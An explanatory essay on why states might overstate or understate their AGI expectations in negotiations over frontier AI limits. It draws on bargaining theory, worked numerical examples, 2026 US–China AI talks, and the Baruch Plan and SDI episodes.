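# How states may misstate their AGI expectations when bargaining over limits on AI

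## How different expectations about AGI could make a deal possible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it more loosely as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Forecasters disagree about when such systems will arrive, and governments may disagree about how large the effects would be. The expectations of the United States and China matter most, because their companies build most of the world's leading AI models.

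The two countries could one day agree to frontier limits, which are restrictions on developing the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. A treaty might cap the computing power used to train a single model, or require developers to stop once a model passes some capability threshold. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, but senior Chinese AI figures have rejected his calls to slow down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Rules about the use of AI, such as a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions or to warn the other side after an accident, are not frontier limits, because they leave each country free to train whatever models it likes.

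A state that accepts frontier limits will want something in return. Part of the return is the rival's own restraint, and the rest could come from other business between the two countries. China, for example, controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which semiconductor and weapons makers need. Beijing has put off a ban on selling them to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Washington can raise or lower tariffs and license the sale of advanced chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments have also proposed tariff cuts under a US$30 billion framework.

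Some of these concessions would work better than others in exchange for limits on AI. The minerals suspension lasts two months, whereas a state that stops frontier development may fall behind for years. Chips are awkward because they help the buyer build the systems that the agreement restricts, and because a government that expects much from AI will value them more than one that does not. Farm trade has no such connection with AI, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and semiconductor export controls.

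### Why disagreement can help

Suppose a landowner is sure there is no oil under his field, while his neighbour is fairly sure there is. The owner will sell the drilling rights for little, the neighbour will pay more than that, and any price in between suits them both. If the owner came to agree with his neighbour, he would ask for much more, and there might be no sale. A deal to limit frontier AI could work in much the same way, except that the state that expects AGI would be paying the more sceptical state not to pursue it.

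A *sceptical state*, which privately puts a low value on AGI, expects to lose little by giving up frontier development. A *convinced state*, which privately puts a high value on AGI, has reason to fear a rival developing it first and will make concessions to prevent that. Both can prefer the agreement to no agreement when they sign it, even though one state's expectations will prove more accurate than the other's.

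There is some reason to think that expectations in the two countries differ. CNAS says that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. This is an outside assessment, and the same report calls China's approach messy and still developing. Two governments could also reach a deal while agreeing exactly on the odds of AGI, if one feared the other's success more than the other wanted it. Disagreement widens the range of possible deals when the more sceptical government is the one that must be compensated.

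### What goes into a valuation

A state's valuation of AGI is what it thinks unrestricted frontier development is worth to it. This depends on the chance that AGI comes, when it comes, how much the state would gain, and how much harm it would suffer. As a rough formula:

valuation = chance × (gain − harm) × discount for delay

The discount is a number between 0 and 1, and it shrinks as the expected date recedes.

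How likely a government thinks AGI is depends heavily on how it defines AGI. It can truthfully call AGI very unlikely, meaning a machine that equals people in every respect, while expecting models good enough to transform its army. The second expectation is the one that matters in bargaining, because limits on frontier AI would block those models too.

Timing matters partly because most governments would rather have a benefit now than in twenty years, and partly because agreements end. Under a five-year pause, a government that expects AGI in twenty years would lose some groundwork and perhaps a place in the race, but probably not AGI itself. A government that expects AGI in three years would give up far more under the same agreement. However, according to CNAS, the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, it might be unclear even in hindsight whose dates were right.

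AGI could bring a state economic growth, influence over the global information environment and new military capabilities, according to CNAS. To gain these, the state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a tolerable cost, and CNAS warns that converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Two governments may therefore agree that AGI is coming and still differ widely about what it is worth.

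Much of the gain is also relative, because a military advantage is worth most when the rival lacks it. How much a state values that gain therefore depends on where it thinks it stands against its rival. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that didn't believe it could catch up might see little value in its own programme, even if it thought AGI was near and enormously important.

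A government's valuation of AGI also depends on the harm it expects. The harms CNAS includes are political effects and large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend or no longer obey them. CNAS also urges Washington to fund programmes that would reduce the harm to society. If a government expects more harm than gain from AGI, its valuation is negative. It would want to stop even without a deal, so anything a rival gave it for stopping would be a windfall.

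This sum should include only the harm a state expects from its own development. The harm it expects from its rival's AGI would come whether or not it held back itself, but expecting that harm makes it willing to concede more in exchange for the rival's restraint.

### A worked example

Suppose State A wants limits on AI and State B would have to accept them. After accounting for its own costs, A would pay up to 60 for B's acceptance. B's expected loss from accepting is the probability it assigns to AGI times 200, which is the gain from AGI minus the harm, discounted for delay. B would therefore expect to lose 20 if it puts the probability at 10%, and 50 if it puts it at 25%.

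Economists call figures like these reservation prices, meaning the most that a buyer would pay or the least that a seller would accept. The range between them is the bargaining window, which contains every price that both states prefer to no deal.

| | Sceptical B | Convinced B |
|---|---|---|
| B's probability of AGI | 10% | 25% |
| Least that B would accept | 20 | 50 |
| Most that A would pay | 60 | 60 |
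| Bargaining window | 20 to 60 | 50 to 60 |
| Joint gain from a deal | 40 | 10 |

If B is sceptical, a wide range of prices would benefit both sides. At a price of 40, A pays 20 less than its limit and B receives 20 more than it would lose by agreeing. If B is convinced, the same price is 10 less than B would lose, so the deal fails, but a price of 55 would leave each side 5 better off. Once B's probability passes 30%, B would lose more than 60, which is the most A would pay, so no price works for both sides even if they are honest with each other.

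A cannot see any of the figures in the B columns. B's probability is private information, known to B but not to A, and the two possible Bs would accept very different prices. Misrepresentation means deliberately trying to make a rival believe in a valuation that the speaker does not hold. In this example, it would mean a B with a cost of 50 pretending that its cost is 20, or the reverse.

B need not lie about the probability to do this. Take a convinced B, with its 25% and its cost of 50, that wants to look as if its cost were 20. There are several ways to get there:

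- It can say that the chance is 10%.
- It can admit to 25% but put the net worth of AGI at 80 instead of 200, since a quarter of 80 is also 20.
- It can leave the gain alone and exaggerate the harm. If its 200 really consists of a gain of 300 less a harm of 100, a claimed harm of 220 brings the net worth down to 80 again.
- It can misstate the date. A state that discounts the future at 5% a year need only claim that AGI will come nineteen years later than it really expects, and the 50 shrinks to about 20.

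A sceptical B that wants to seem convinced can use the same devices to overstate its expectations. A learns little from checking a single part, because B's experts might publish sincere forecasts of when AGI will arrive while its diplomats misstate what the country would do with it. A state can also distort all four parts slightly, and each distortion may look reasonable on its own.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured what either government would give or accept, and a real deal would involve tariffs, minerals, chips and promises, which have no common unit.

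The example also leaves out that a real deal binds A too, which is what "net of its own costs" refers to. A might value B's restraint at 100 but expect to lose 40 from the limits on its own laboratories, so it would pay at most 60. A's figure therefore depends on its own view of AGI, and neither state can see the other's figure.

The example leaves out B's own benefit from A's restraint. If B expected much from AGI and valued A's restraint at 15, the least it would accept would fall from 50 to 35. A state with high expectations of AGI is more reluctant to give up its own programme, but it also has more to fear from its rival's. Which effect is stronger probably depends on which state is ahead.

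Finally, a state may not have a single valuation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken openly about how his views on chip restrictions differed from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's before he played down the differences in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If two departments disagree about chips, they may well disagree about AGI, and a foreign government that hears both has to guess which will prevail. For simplicity, the example treats each state as a single decision-maker, and it assumes that B would keep its word once paid.

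### Where the US–China talks stood in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has announced a negotiation over limits on frontier AI, so this subject partly concerns possible future talks. Their discussions in 2026 have been narrower.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a May meeting in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. The newsletter aisafetychina described this as the end of a two-year freeze. The Chinese announcement did not give the scope of the talks, but Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

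Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After a summit in Washington later that month, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

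On 10 November Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York. The US and China would share methods of testing models and open a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

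Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition for AI supremacy would continue. This understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump has opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported this remark but gave no details of the rules.

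UDN reported that the next round was confirmed for 27 November, but it is uncertain whether it took place. In December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

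Even these modest talks touch on valuations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. In Chow's report, former American officials valued the talks because they could teach Washington about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. When a Chinese official describes the dangers of AI in these talks, he is making a statement about harm, one of the four parts of a valuation, and he knows that the Americans are listening for what they can learn from it.

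## When a state gains by understating AGI and when by overstating it

A Chinese official who describes the dangers of advanced AI to American negotiators may believe what he says, or he may be exaggerating so that Washington will think Beijing has little interest in AGI. Only the exaggeration is misrepresentation, though several other things can look much like it from abroad.

Governments may state different expectations about AGI because they sincerely disagree. The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two governments might expect different results from the same war because their leaders are biased, they have different secret information, or the question is so complicated that competent analysts reach different answers. Complexity is an especially likely cause of disagreement about AGI. Two governments could read the same papers and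 test the same models, yet one might put the probability of AGI at 10% and the other at 25%.

A state that refuses to discuss its valuation leaves its rival ignorant without planting a false belief. AI makes such secrecy easy because, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, developers can copy, conceal or selectively disclose code, which nobody can do with a missile. Selective disclosure is a borderline case. A laboratory that publishes its failures and hides its successes has not lied, but if its government arranged this to make a rival underrate the country's ambitions, the government is misrepresenting its valuation.

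Leaders can also deceive themselves. Fearon's example is a government that comes to believe its own nationalist rhetoric about the courage of its soldiers. A government that has told its parliament for years that AGI is close might likewise come to believe it and plan accordingly. It would then be reporting its valuation honestly, even though its belief about AGI was mistaken.

Finally, officials in the same government may disagree about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events have "effectively proven wrong". Others in the Trump administration take the prospect more seriously. An analyst in Beijing who collected these officials' statements would find contradictions even if none of them had lied.

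### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

Fearon wanted to know why states fight wars when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. To show that such a split exists in general, Fearon assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling on war, and that the states can divide whatever is in dispute or make up the difference with other payments.

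The next premise is that each state knows something its rival cannot see, such as how well its army would perform or how much it cares about the issue. This private knowledge alone should not prevent a settlement, because both states would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not just ask the British and Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

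Fearon's answer is that states want good terms as well as peace. If a rival concedes more to a state that seems ready to fight, a state that is not ready has a reason to claim that it is. He shows this with a model in which State B can announce anything it likes, without penalty, before State A makes a demand. If some announcement led A to demand less, every kind of B would make it, so A would learn nothing from it. A therefore makes the same demand it would have made if B had stayed silent. Sometimes that demand is too high and the states fight, although there were terms both would have preferred to fighting. Fearon acknowledges that such announcements can matter in some other bargaining situations.

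The crisis before the First World War shows both kinds of misrepresentation. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor hid how firmly his government supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor.

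If a negotiation over frontier limits failed, the result would normally be continued AI development, not war. The reasoning is otherwise similar, with B's valuation of AGI taking the place of its willingness to fight. But war always destroys something, so under Fearon's assumptions there is always some settlement that both sides prefer to it, whereas both sides may want AI development to continue. Misrepresentation can only prevent a deal that was otherwise possible. In the earlier example, no price works once B puts the probability of AGI above 30%, even if B is honest about its estimate.

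States with secrets and reasons to lie often reach agreement anyway. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and that explaining any particular war is rather like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon also describes a second obstacle, that states may not trust each other to keep a bargain even when they know each other's valuations. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the more serious of the two problems for advanced AI.

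### How a state's position determines the lie

In Fearon's model, B wants to look more willing to fight than it is. With AGI, whether a state gains by understating or overstating its expectations depends on what it is trying to achieve.

| What the state is trying to do | What it misstates | What it hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell its own restraint | Overstates AGI's value to itself | A higher price |
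| Buy a rival's restraint | Understates its need for a deal | A lower price |
| Avoid export controls, sabotage or a faster rival | Understates AGI's value to itself | Freedom to carry on |
| Discourage a competitor | Overstates its commitment to AGI | A rival that gives up |
| Win funds at home | Overstates the promise of AGI or the threat from abroad | A larger budget |

The simplest case is a state that offers to limit its AI development in exchange for concessions. If it doubts that AGI is near, it would stop frontier development for concessions worth 20 to it, but it can ask for 50 if its rival thinks it expects AGI soon. Governments have sought this kind of advantage from weapons too. Some American officials valued the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983, partly as something to trade away.

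The buyer wants to seem less eager for a deal than it is, and it can do this by either understating or overstating AGI. In the earlier example, State A values B's restraint at 100 and expects to lose 40 from the limits on its own laboratories, so it would pay up to 60. Suppose it wants B to think that it would pay at most 30. It could claim that B's AGI would harm it by only 70. It could instead claim that it would lose 70 from the limits on its own laboratories, which means overstating what AGI is worth to it. Or it could say that AGI is half as likely as it thinks, which halves both figures and also gives 30.

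If B is sceptical and the two states split the difference, the pretence lowers the price from 40 to 25, but if B is convinced and needs at least 50, it prevents a deal that A wanted.

The United States and China would probably each have to accept limits, so each would be both offering restraint and seeking it from the other. Each would ideally claim that its own AI programme is extremely valuable and that its rival's is nothing to worry about. This is hard to defend, because most reasons for valuing one's own AGI are also reasons to fear someone else's.

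### Why a convinced state may pretend to be sceptical

In late 1950 China wanted to stop American-led United Nations forces from taking over North Korea. It issued warnings but hid the army that would have made the warnings believable. By the time the UN forces began a major offensive on 24 November, China had moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, but American commanders thought there were at most about 70,000. The Chinese counter-attack defeated the offensive.

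In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) asks why a state that wanted to deter an attack would conceal its strength. He argues that China had two aims that required opposite behaviour. A visible army might have persuaded the Americans to stop, but if it had not, American aircraft could have attacked the troops before they reached the battlefield, and Washington could have put more effort into the war.

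Slantchev models this as two states bargaining over a prize. The first state, which alone knows whether it is weak or strong, demands a share. The second can accept or fight, and if it fights it can buy extra arms, which are worth the money only against a strong opponent. A strong state can usually get better terms by proving its strength, but in some equilibria it sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one. It then gets worse terms if the second state accepts, but faces an enemy without the extra arms if the second state fights.

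Such feints become more common as the rival's cost of arming rises, because the rival then wants stronger evidence before it spends the money. Slantchev also finds that feints become less common when extra arms would help the rival more, because the rival is then readier to arm on slight suspicion, even though a strong state also has more to gain from deceiving it.

Slantchev suggests that the mechanism applies wherever a threat, if the rival believes it, might trigger a response that weakens the threatener. A state that openly expects great things from AGI could trigger several such responses. For China, the most plausible is tighter control of chip exports. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's chip controls, along with a belief that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Some of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close,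 which weakens the case for restricting chips. Controls are also costly for the United States, where Nvidia and industry groups have lobbied against tightening them. In Slantchev's terms, the United States has a high cost of arming, which should give China more reason to feign indifference to AGI.

Beijing could gain only so much this way, because the American officials who favoured controls acted on their own beliefs about AGI as well as on what they thought China believed. Transformer cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned that the Chinese Communist Party would one day wake up to AGI. Someone who expects that will want to restrict chips even if China is truly uninterested today.

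A state might also fear sabotage. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers attacks meant to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. The attacker might fire missiles at data centres, hack into AI models or assassinate researchers. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that American AI could provoke preventive action because adversaries see it as a severe threat, even if it could never give the United States decisive power.

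Patell and Guest note that experts differ dramatically about the likelihood of preventive conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that cyberattacks might not do enough damage and that strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get to AGI first and then put the technology to better use. For the United States and China, export controls are therefore a more immediate reason than sabotage to hide how highly they value AGI.

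The last danger is that saying AGI is three years away gives a complacent rival a reason to start its own programme, so a government may prefer to say nothing or to sound unimpressed. Stalin belittled the atomic bomb in public while Soviet scientists were working to build one.

Open societies may find this kind of concealment harder. Slantchev argues that democracies could be at a disadvantage in a crisis because public debate reveals how determined their leaders are. Patell and Guest observe that several American companies openly say they are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If Beijing still makes that connection, an American government that was truly sceptical about AGI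 might have trouble convincing anyone of its scepticism.

### Exaggerating to deter rivals or raise money

A state might exaggerate its commitment to AGI, hoping that competitors will give up. Fearon describes a similar motive in war, where states overstate their willingness to fight to deter future challenges. The tactic could work on a rival that already thinks it is hopelessly behind, but it could easily backfire on one that thinks it can catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponent sees its own incentives differently, and that the opponent is substantially less likely to race if the first country holds back. Some observers think China believes it can catch up, so American boasts seem more likely to encourage Chinese spending than to discourage it.

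Money is a more dependable motive for overstating AGI. Mueller notes that companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because it helps to attract investment, and that their voices are louder than the government's. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman was speaking for a company, and he was describing China's ambitions, not how much America valued AGI. But a military or science ministry that wants a larger budget could use the same argument.

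These appeals may be sincere, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China believe what they say. But foreigners hear them too, which makes a negotiator's job harder. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

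### A worked example with a penalty

A state can have motives to overstate and to understate at the same time. State B, from the earlier example, would accept 20 for its restraint if sceptical and 50 if convinced. Suppose A offers the least it thinks B will take, and B can make A believe that B is either sceptical or convinced. Suppose also that A imposes export controls whenever it thinks B is convinced, with or without a deal, and that these controls reduce B's payoff by *d*.

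B's net result is the payment it receives, minus what it loses by accepting the limits, minus the cost of any controls.

| | A thinks B is sceptical and offers 20 | A thinks B is convinced and offers 50 |
|---|---|---|
| B is really sceptical | 20 − 20 = 0 | 50 − 20 − *d* = 30 − *d* |
| B is really convinced | B refuses: 0 | 50 − 50 − *d* = −*d* |

With no controls, *d* is zero and a sceptical B gains 30 by pretending to be convinced. The gain shrinks as *d* rises and disappears when *d* reaches 30. Above that, a sceptical B would rather A knew the truth.

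A convinced B prefers to pass as a sceptic whenever *d* is greater than zero. A will then offer B only 20, but B can refuse the offer and avoid the controls. A misses a deal in which it would have paid 50 for something worth 60 to it.

When *d* is between 0 and 30, each kind of B wants A to mistake it for the other. With *d* at 10, a sceptical B gains 20 by claiming to expect AGI, while a convinced B avoids losing 10 by claiming not to. A cannot find out what B expects by believing the opposite of what B says, because B would then change its claim. Once *d* is above 30, both kinds of B claim not to expect AGI, though this is true only of the sceptic.

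These results depend partly on A driving a hard bargain. If A split the gains equally, it would offer 40 if it thought B was sceptical and 55 if it thought B was convinced. A sceptical B would then overstate its valuation only if *d* were below 15, and a convinced B would hide its valuation only if *d* were above 5. Both would have less to gain from lying, because a truthful B would get some profit from the deal.

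The refusal might also reveal that B is convinced. A real sceptic should accept an offer slightly above 20, so A may become suspicious when B turns it down, and impose the controls after all. B would then have gained only some time. If *d* were 40, B would lose 40 by refusing but only 30 by accepting 20 for restraint that costs it 50, so it would do better to accept. A rival that accepts a low offer is therefore not necessarily sceptical.

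Only penalties that depend on A's opinion of B count towards *d*. If Washington would restrict chip sales whatever it thought of Beijing's plans, the restrictions might hurt China badly without giving it any reason to misstate its valuation.

### Objections

Governments may not calculate like this. Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, although he thinks conflicts of interest within countries are very important in practice. Public claims about AGI come from companies, ministries and generals with different aims, and some have nothing to do with bargaining, so it is risky to infer a national strategy from any one statement. But officials can respond to these incentives without calculating, by noticing which claims bring them money or trouble. The problem can also arise when no one lies. Russia's warning in July 1914 was true, but it failed because the Germans could see why Russia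 might have bluffed.

Leaders may also mean what they say. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 finding by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment shows that it is racing to AGI. Investment is better evidence than speeches, because a state that underspends to look uninterested also slows its own programme. However, China has limited access to advanced chips and less capital to spend, so its lower investment may reflect these limits as well as its intentions.

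Another objection is that a state may get caught. Spies might obtain its internal forecasts, or an official might leak them. Suppose a sceptical B expects a 30% chance of exposure, and exposure would mean a loss of trust worth 40 but let B keep the payment. The expected loss is 12, so B would pretend to be convinced only if *d* were below 18 instead of 30. Fearon also accepts that announcements can become more believable when states deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to have a reputation worth protecting.

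Concern for reputation may do less to deter states from deception about AGI than about other matters. A state's valuation of AGI is largely a forecast, and a government whose forecast turns out wrong can say it made an honest mistake. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. They also warn that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had decisive power, because the gains from using that power might far exceed any damage to its reputation.

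## Arms negotiations in which a state misstated what a weapon was worth to it

Governments seldom admit that they misstated what a weapon was worth to them, so the best evidence comes from archives opened decades later, which let historians compare a leader's public claims with his orders and private remarks. This does not always settle whether he was lying, partly because his officials often disagreed about the weapon.

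### Stalin and the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Harry Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control every stage of developing and using atomic energy. Once it could ensure that no other country could build a bomb, the United States would eliminate its stockpile, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Baruch also wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. An earlier American draft had left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy.

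Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, with inspection and penalties that might follow later (Pilat 1988, *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*). Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

While the talks continued, Stalin claimed to be indifferent to the bomb. In September 1946 he told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. He added that the American monopoly would not last.

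Stalin's orders suggest that he valued the bomb much more highly than he claimed. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of it. In January 1946 he told the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to work on a grand scale and ask for whatever he needed, although the war had left much of the country in ruins. The CIA estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the project, most of them mining uranium. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, less than a week before the UN commission voted on the Baruch Plan.

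Historians disagree about how much of Stalin's indifference was a pose. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard account, thinks that Stalin belittled the bomb largely to stop the Americans from intimidating him with it, but also sincerely doubted that it could win a war against the Soviet Union at the time. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and Soviet military doctrine took little account of nuclear weapons until after Stalin's death in 1953. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), puts more weight on signs that the bomb impressed Stalin, such as his telling the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas in 1948 that it was a powerful thing.

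Both views could be right, because a weapon that does little to win a war can still be very effective at frightening governments. Stalin may have told Werth roughly what he thought of the bomb's usefulness in battle while hiding how badly he wanted one.

Stalin had a reason to hide how much he thought the bomb was worth. He wanted the Americans to give up their bombs, and they could have demanded more in return if they knew how much he valued this. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, concludes that he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. It therefore made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable.

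The cables also show that Soviet officials improved their alternative when it failed to convince others. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. His offer became more accommodating as his first reactor neared completion.

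The Soviet claims were not very consistent, and an American could not have taken Stalin's remarks to Werth seriously without ignoring his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin had said that atomic bombs alarm only the nervous, but Molotov told the UN General Assembly on 29 October that banning them was the most important part of disarmament. In the same speech, he hinted that the Soviet Union might develop atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

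There is little sign that the remarks misled American officials about Soviet aims. The officials expected a Soviet bomb but misjudged when it would come. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The mistake was due more to poor information about Soviet uranium and industry than to anything Stalin said, so secrecy probably helped him more than pretending to be indifferent did.

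The UN commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Stalin opposed the plan because he was close to having a bomb, although his first test was still 32 months away. Pilat, writing at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the Cold War, thought the Soviets could not accept any plan that made their inferiority permanent. Forty years after the negotiations, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one.

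If Gromyko was right, no deal would have been acceptable to both sides, and honesty about the bomb would not have changed that. In that case, Stalin's statements about the bomb and his counter-proposals only made it harder for outsiders to see that the negotiation was hopeless.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers in space. Soviet leaders saw this as a threat because even an imperfect defence might stop the few missiles they would have left to retaliate with after an American first strike.

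Reagan said his scientists thought the SDI missile defence system was practical and could have it ready to deploy "within a very few years". Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he knew the programme had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986. Ken Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, later wrote that the president had vastly exaggerated what SDI could do.

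De Wolf's *SDI and Arms Control* shows that other American officials had been scaling down the promise almost from the start. By October 1983, a study for the Pentagon assumed that the United States would keep its offensive missiles alongside any defences. A Pentagon publication of April 1984 referred to reducing the military value of ballistic missiles but did not mention eliminating them. In January 1985 the government published a pamphlet with a foreword by Reagan about ending the nuclear threat, but the main text said that SDI could not do this by itself. Moscow could therefore learn from published documents that American expectations were lower than the president's speeches suggested.

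Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the administration also played down how SDI might destabilise relations between the superpowers, while emphasising how it would stabilise them. Washington thus exaggerated how well the shield would protect Americans and minimised the danger it posed to Soviet forces. Exaggerating the protection made SDI more valuable as a bargaining chip, but minimising the danger gave the Soviets less reason to make concessions in return for limits on it.

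Opinions differed as widely in Moscow as in Washington. The entry below on the Velikhov commission comes from Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which uses papers kept by a Soviet defence adviser. The other entries come from Yonas.

| Who | View of SDI |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | A system could be ready to deploy within a few years |
| George Shultz, US secretary of state | There was little to give up, so it was worth trading |
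| Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov | The Americans were unlikely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000 |
| Soviet negotiators and military experts, as Velikhov recalled them | The Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990 |
| Oleg Baklanov, a leader of the Soviet arms industry | It was a bluff, and the Americans would waste money on it |

Mikhail Gorbachev's own beliefs are harder to establish. Before his 1986 summit with Reagan, military briefers told him that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based missile defence. Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been sure the Americans already possessed a successful technology. But Soviet scientists had given Gorbachev plenty of evidence that SDI had weak foundations.

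Before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Shultz had advised him to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think it was an overcoat. Reagan would then have been overstating the value of what he was giving up, as a seller might. At the summit, the Soviets offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, and the two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the Soviets withdrew their concessions.

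The plan failed because Reagan did not share Shultz's valuation. He seems to have believed what he said about SDI, and he would not trade it even for an agreement he badly wanted. Yonas thinks the limit would hardly have held the program back, since his scientists had years of laboratory work to do and the definition of a laboratory was open to argument. There was a wide range of possible deals at Reykjavik if SDI was worth what Shultz thought, but there may have been none at the value Reagan placed on it. A foreign negotiator who had correctly guessed what the American experts thought would still have misjudged what the president would accept.

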